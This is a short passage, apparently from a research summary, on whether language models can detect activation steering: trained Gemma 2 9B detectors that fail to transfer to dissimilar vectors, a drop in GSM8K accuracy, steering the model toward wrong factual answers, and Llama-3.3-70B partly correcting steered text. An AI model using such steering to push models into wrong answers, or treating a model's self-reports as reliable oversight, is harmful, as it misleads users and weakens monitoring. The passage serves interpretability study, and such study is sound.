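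The trained detectors' 95.5% detection rate did not extend to all vectors. A Gemma 2 9B model recognized vectors from other extraction methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but it recognized only 1% of those from one dissimilar method. It also reported a concept 6% of the time when the researchers added random noise. Training lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%.

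Detecting the change did not help the models resist it either. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered the trained Gemma model towards wrong answers to factual questions, it gave the intended wrong answer in 39.6% of cases, compared with 14.1% before the training. Part of the difference arises because untrained models more often produced garbled text at high steering strengths. Still, a model can evidently report a change to its activations without that report affecting the rest of its output.

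Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected its off-topic text without identifying the cause. In the example in *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), the corrected answer about probability still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.
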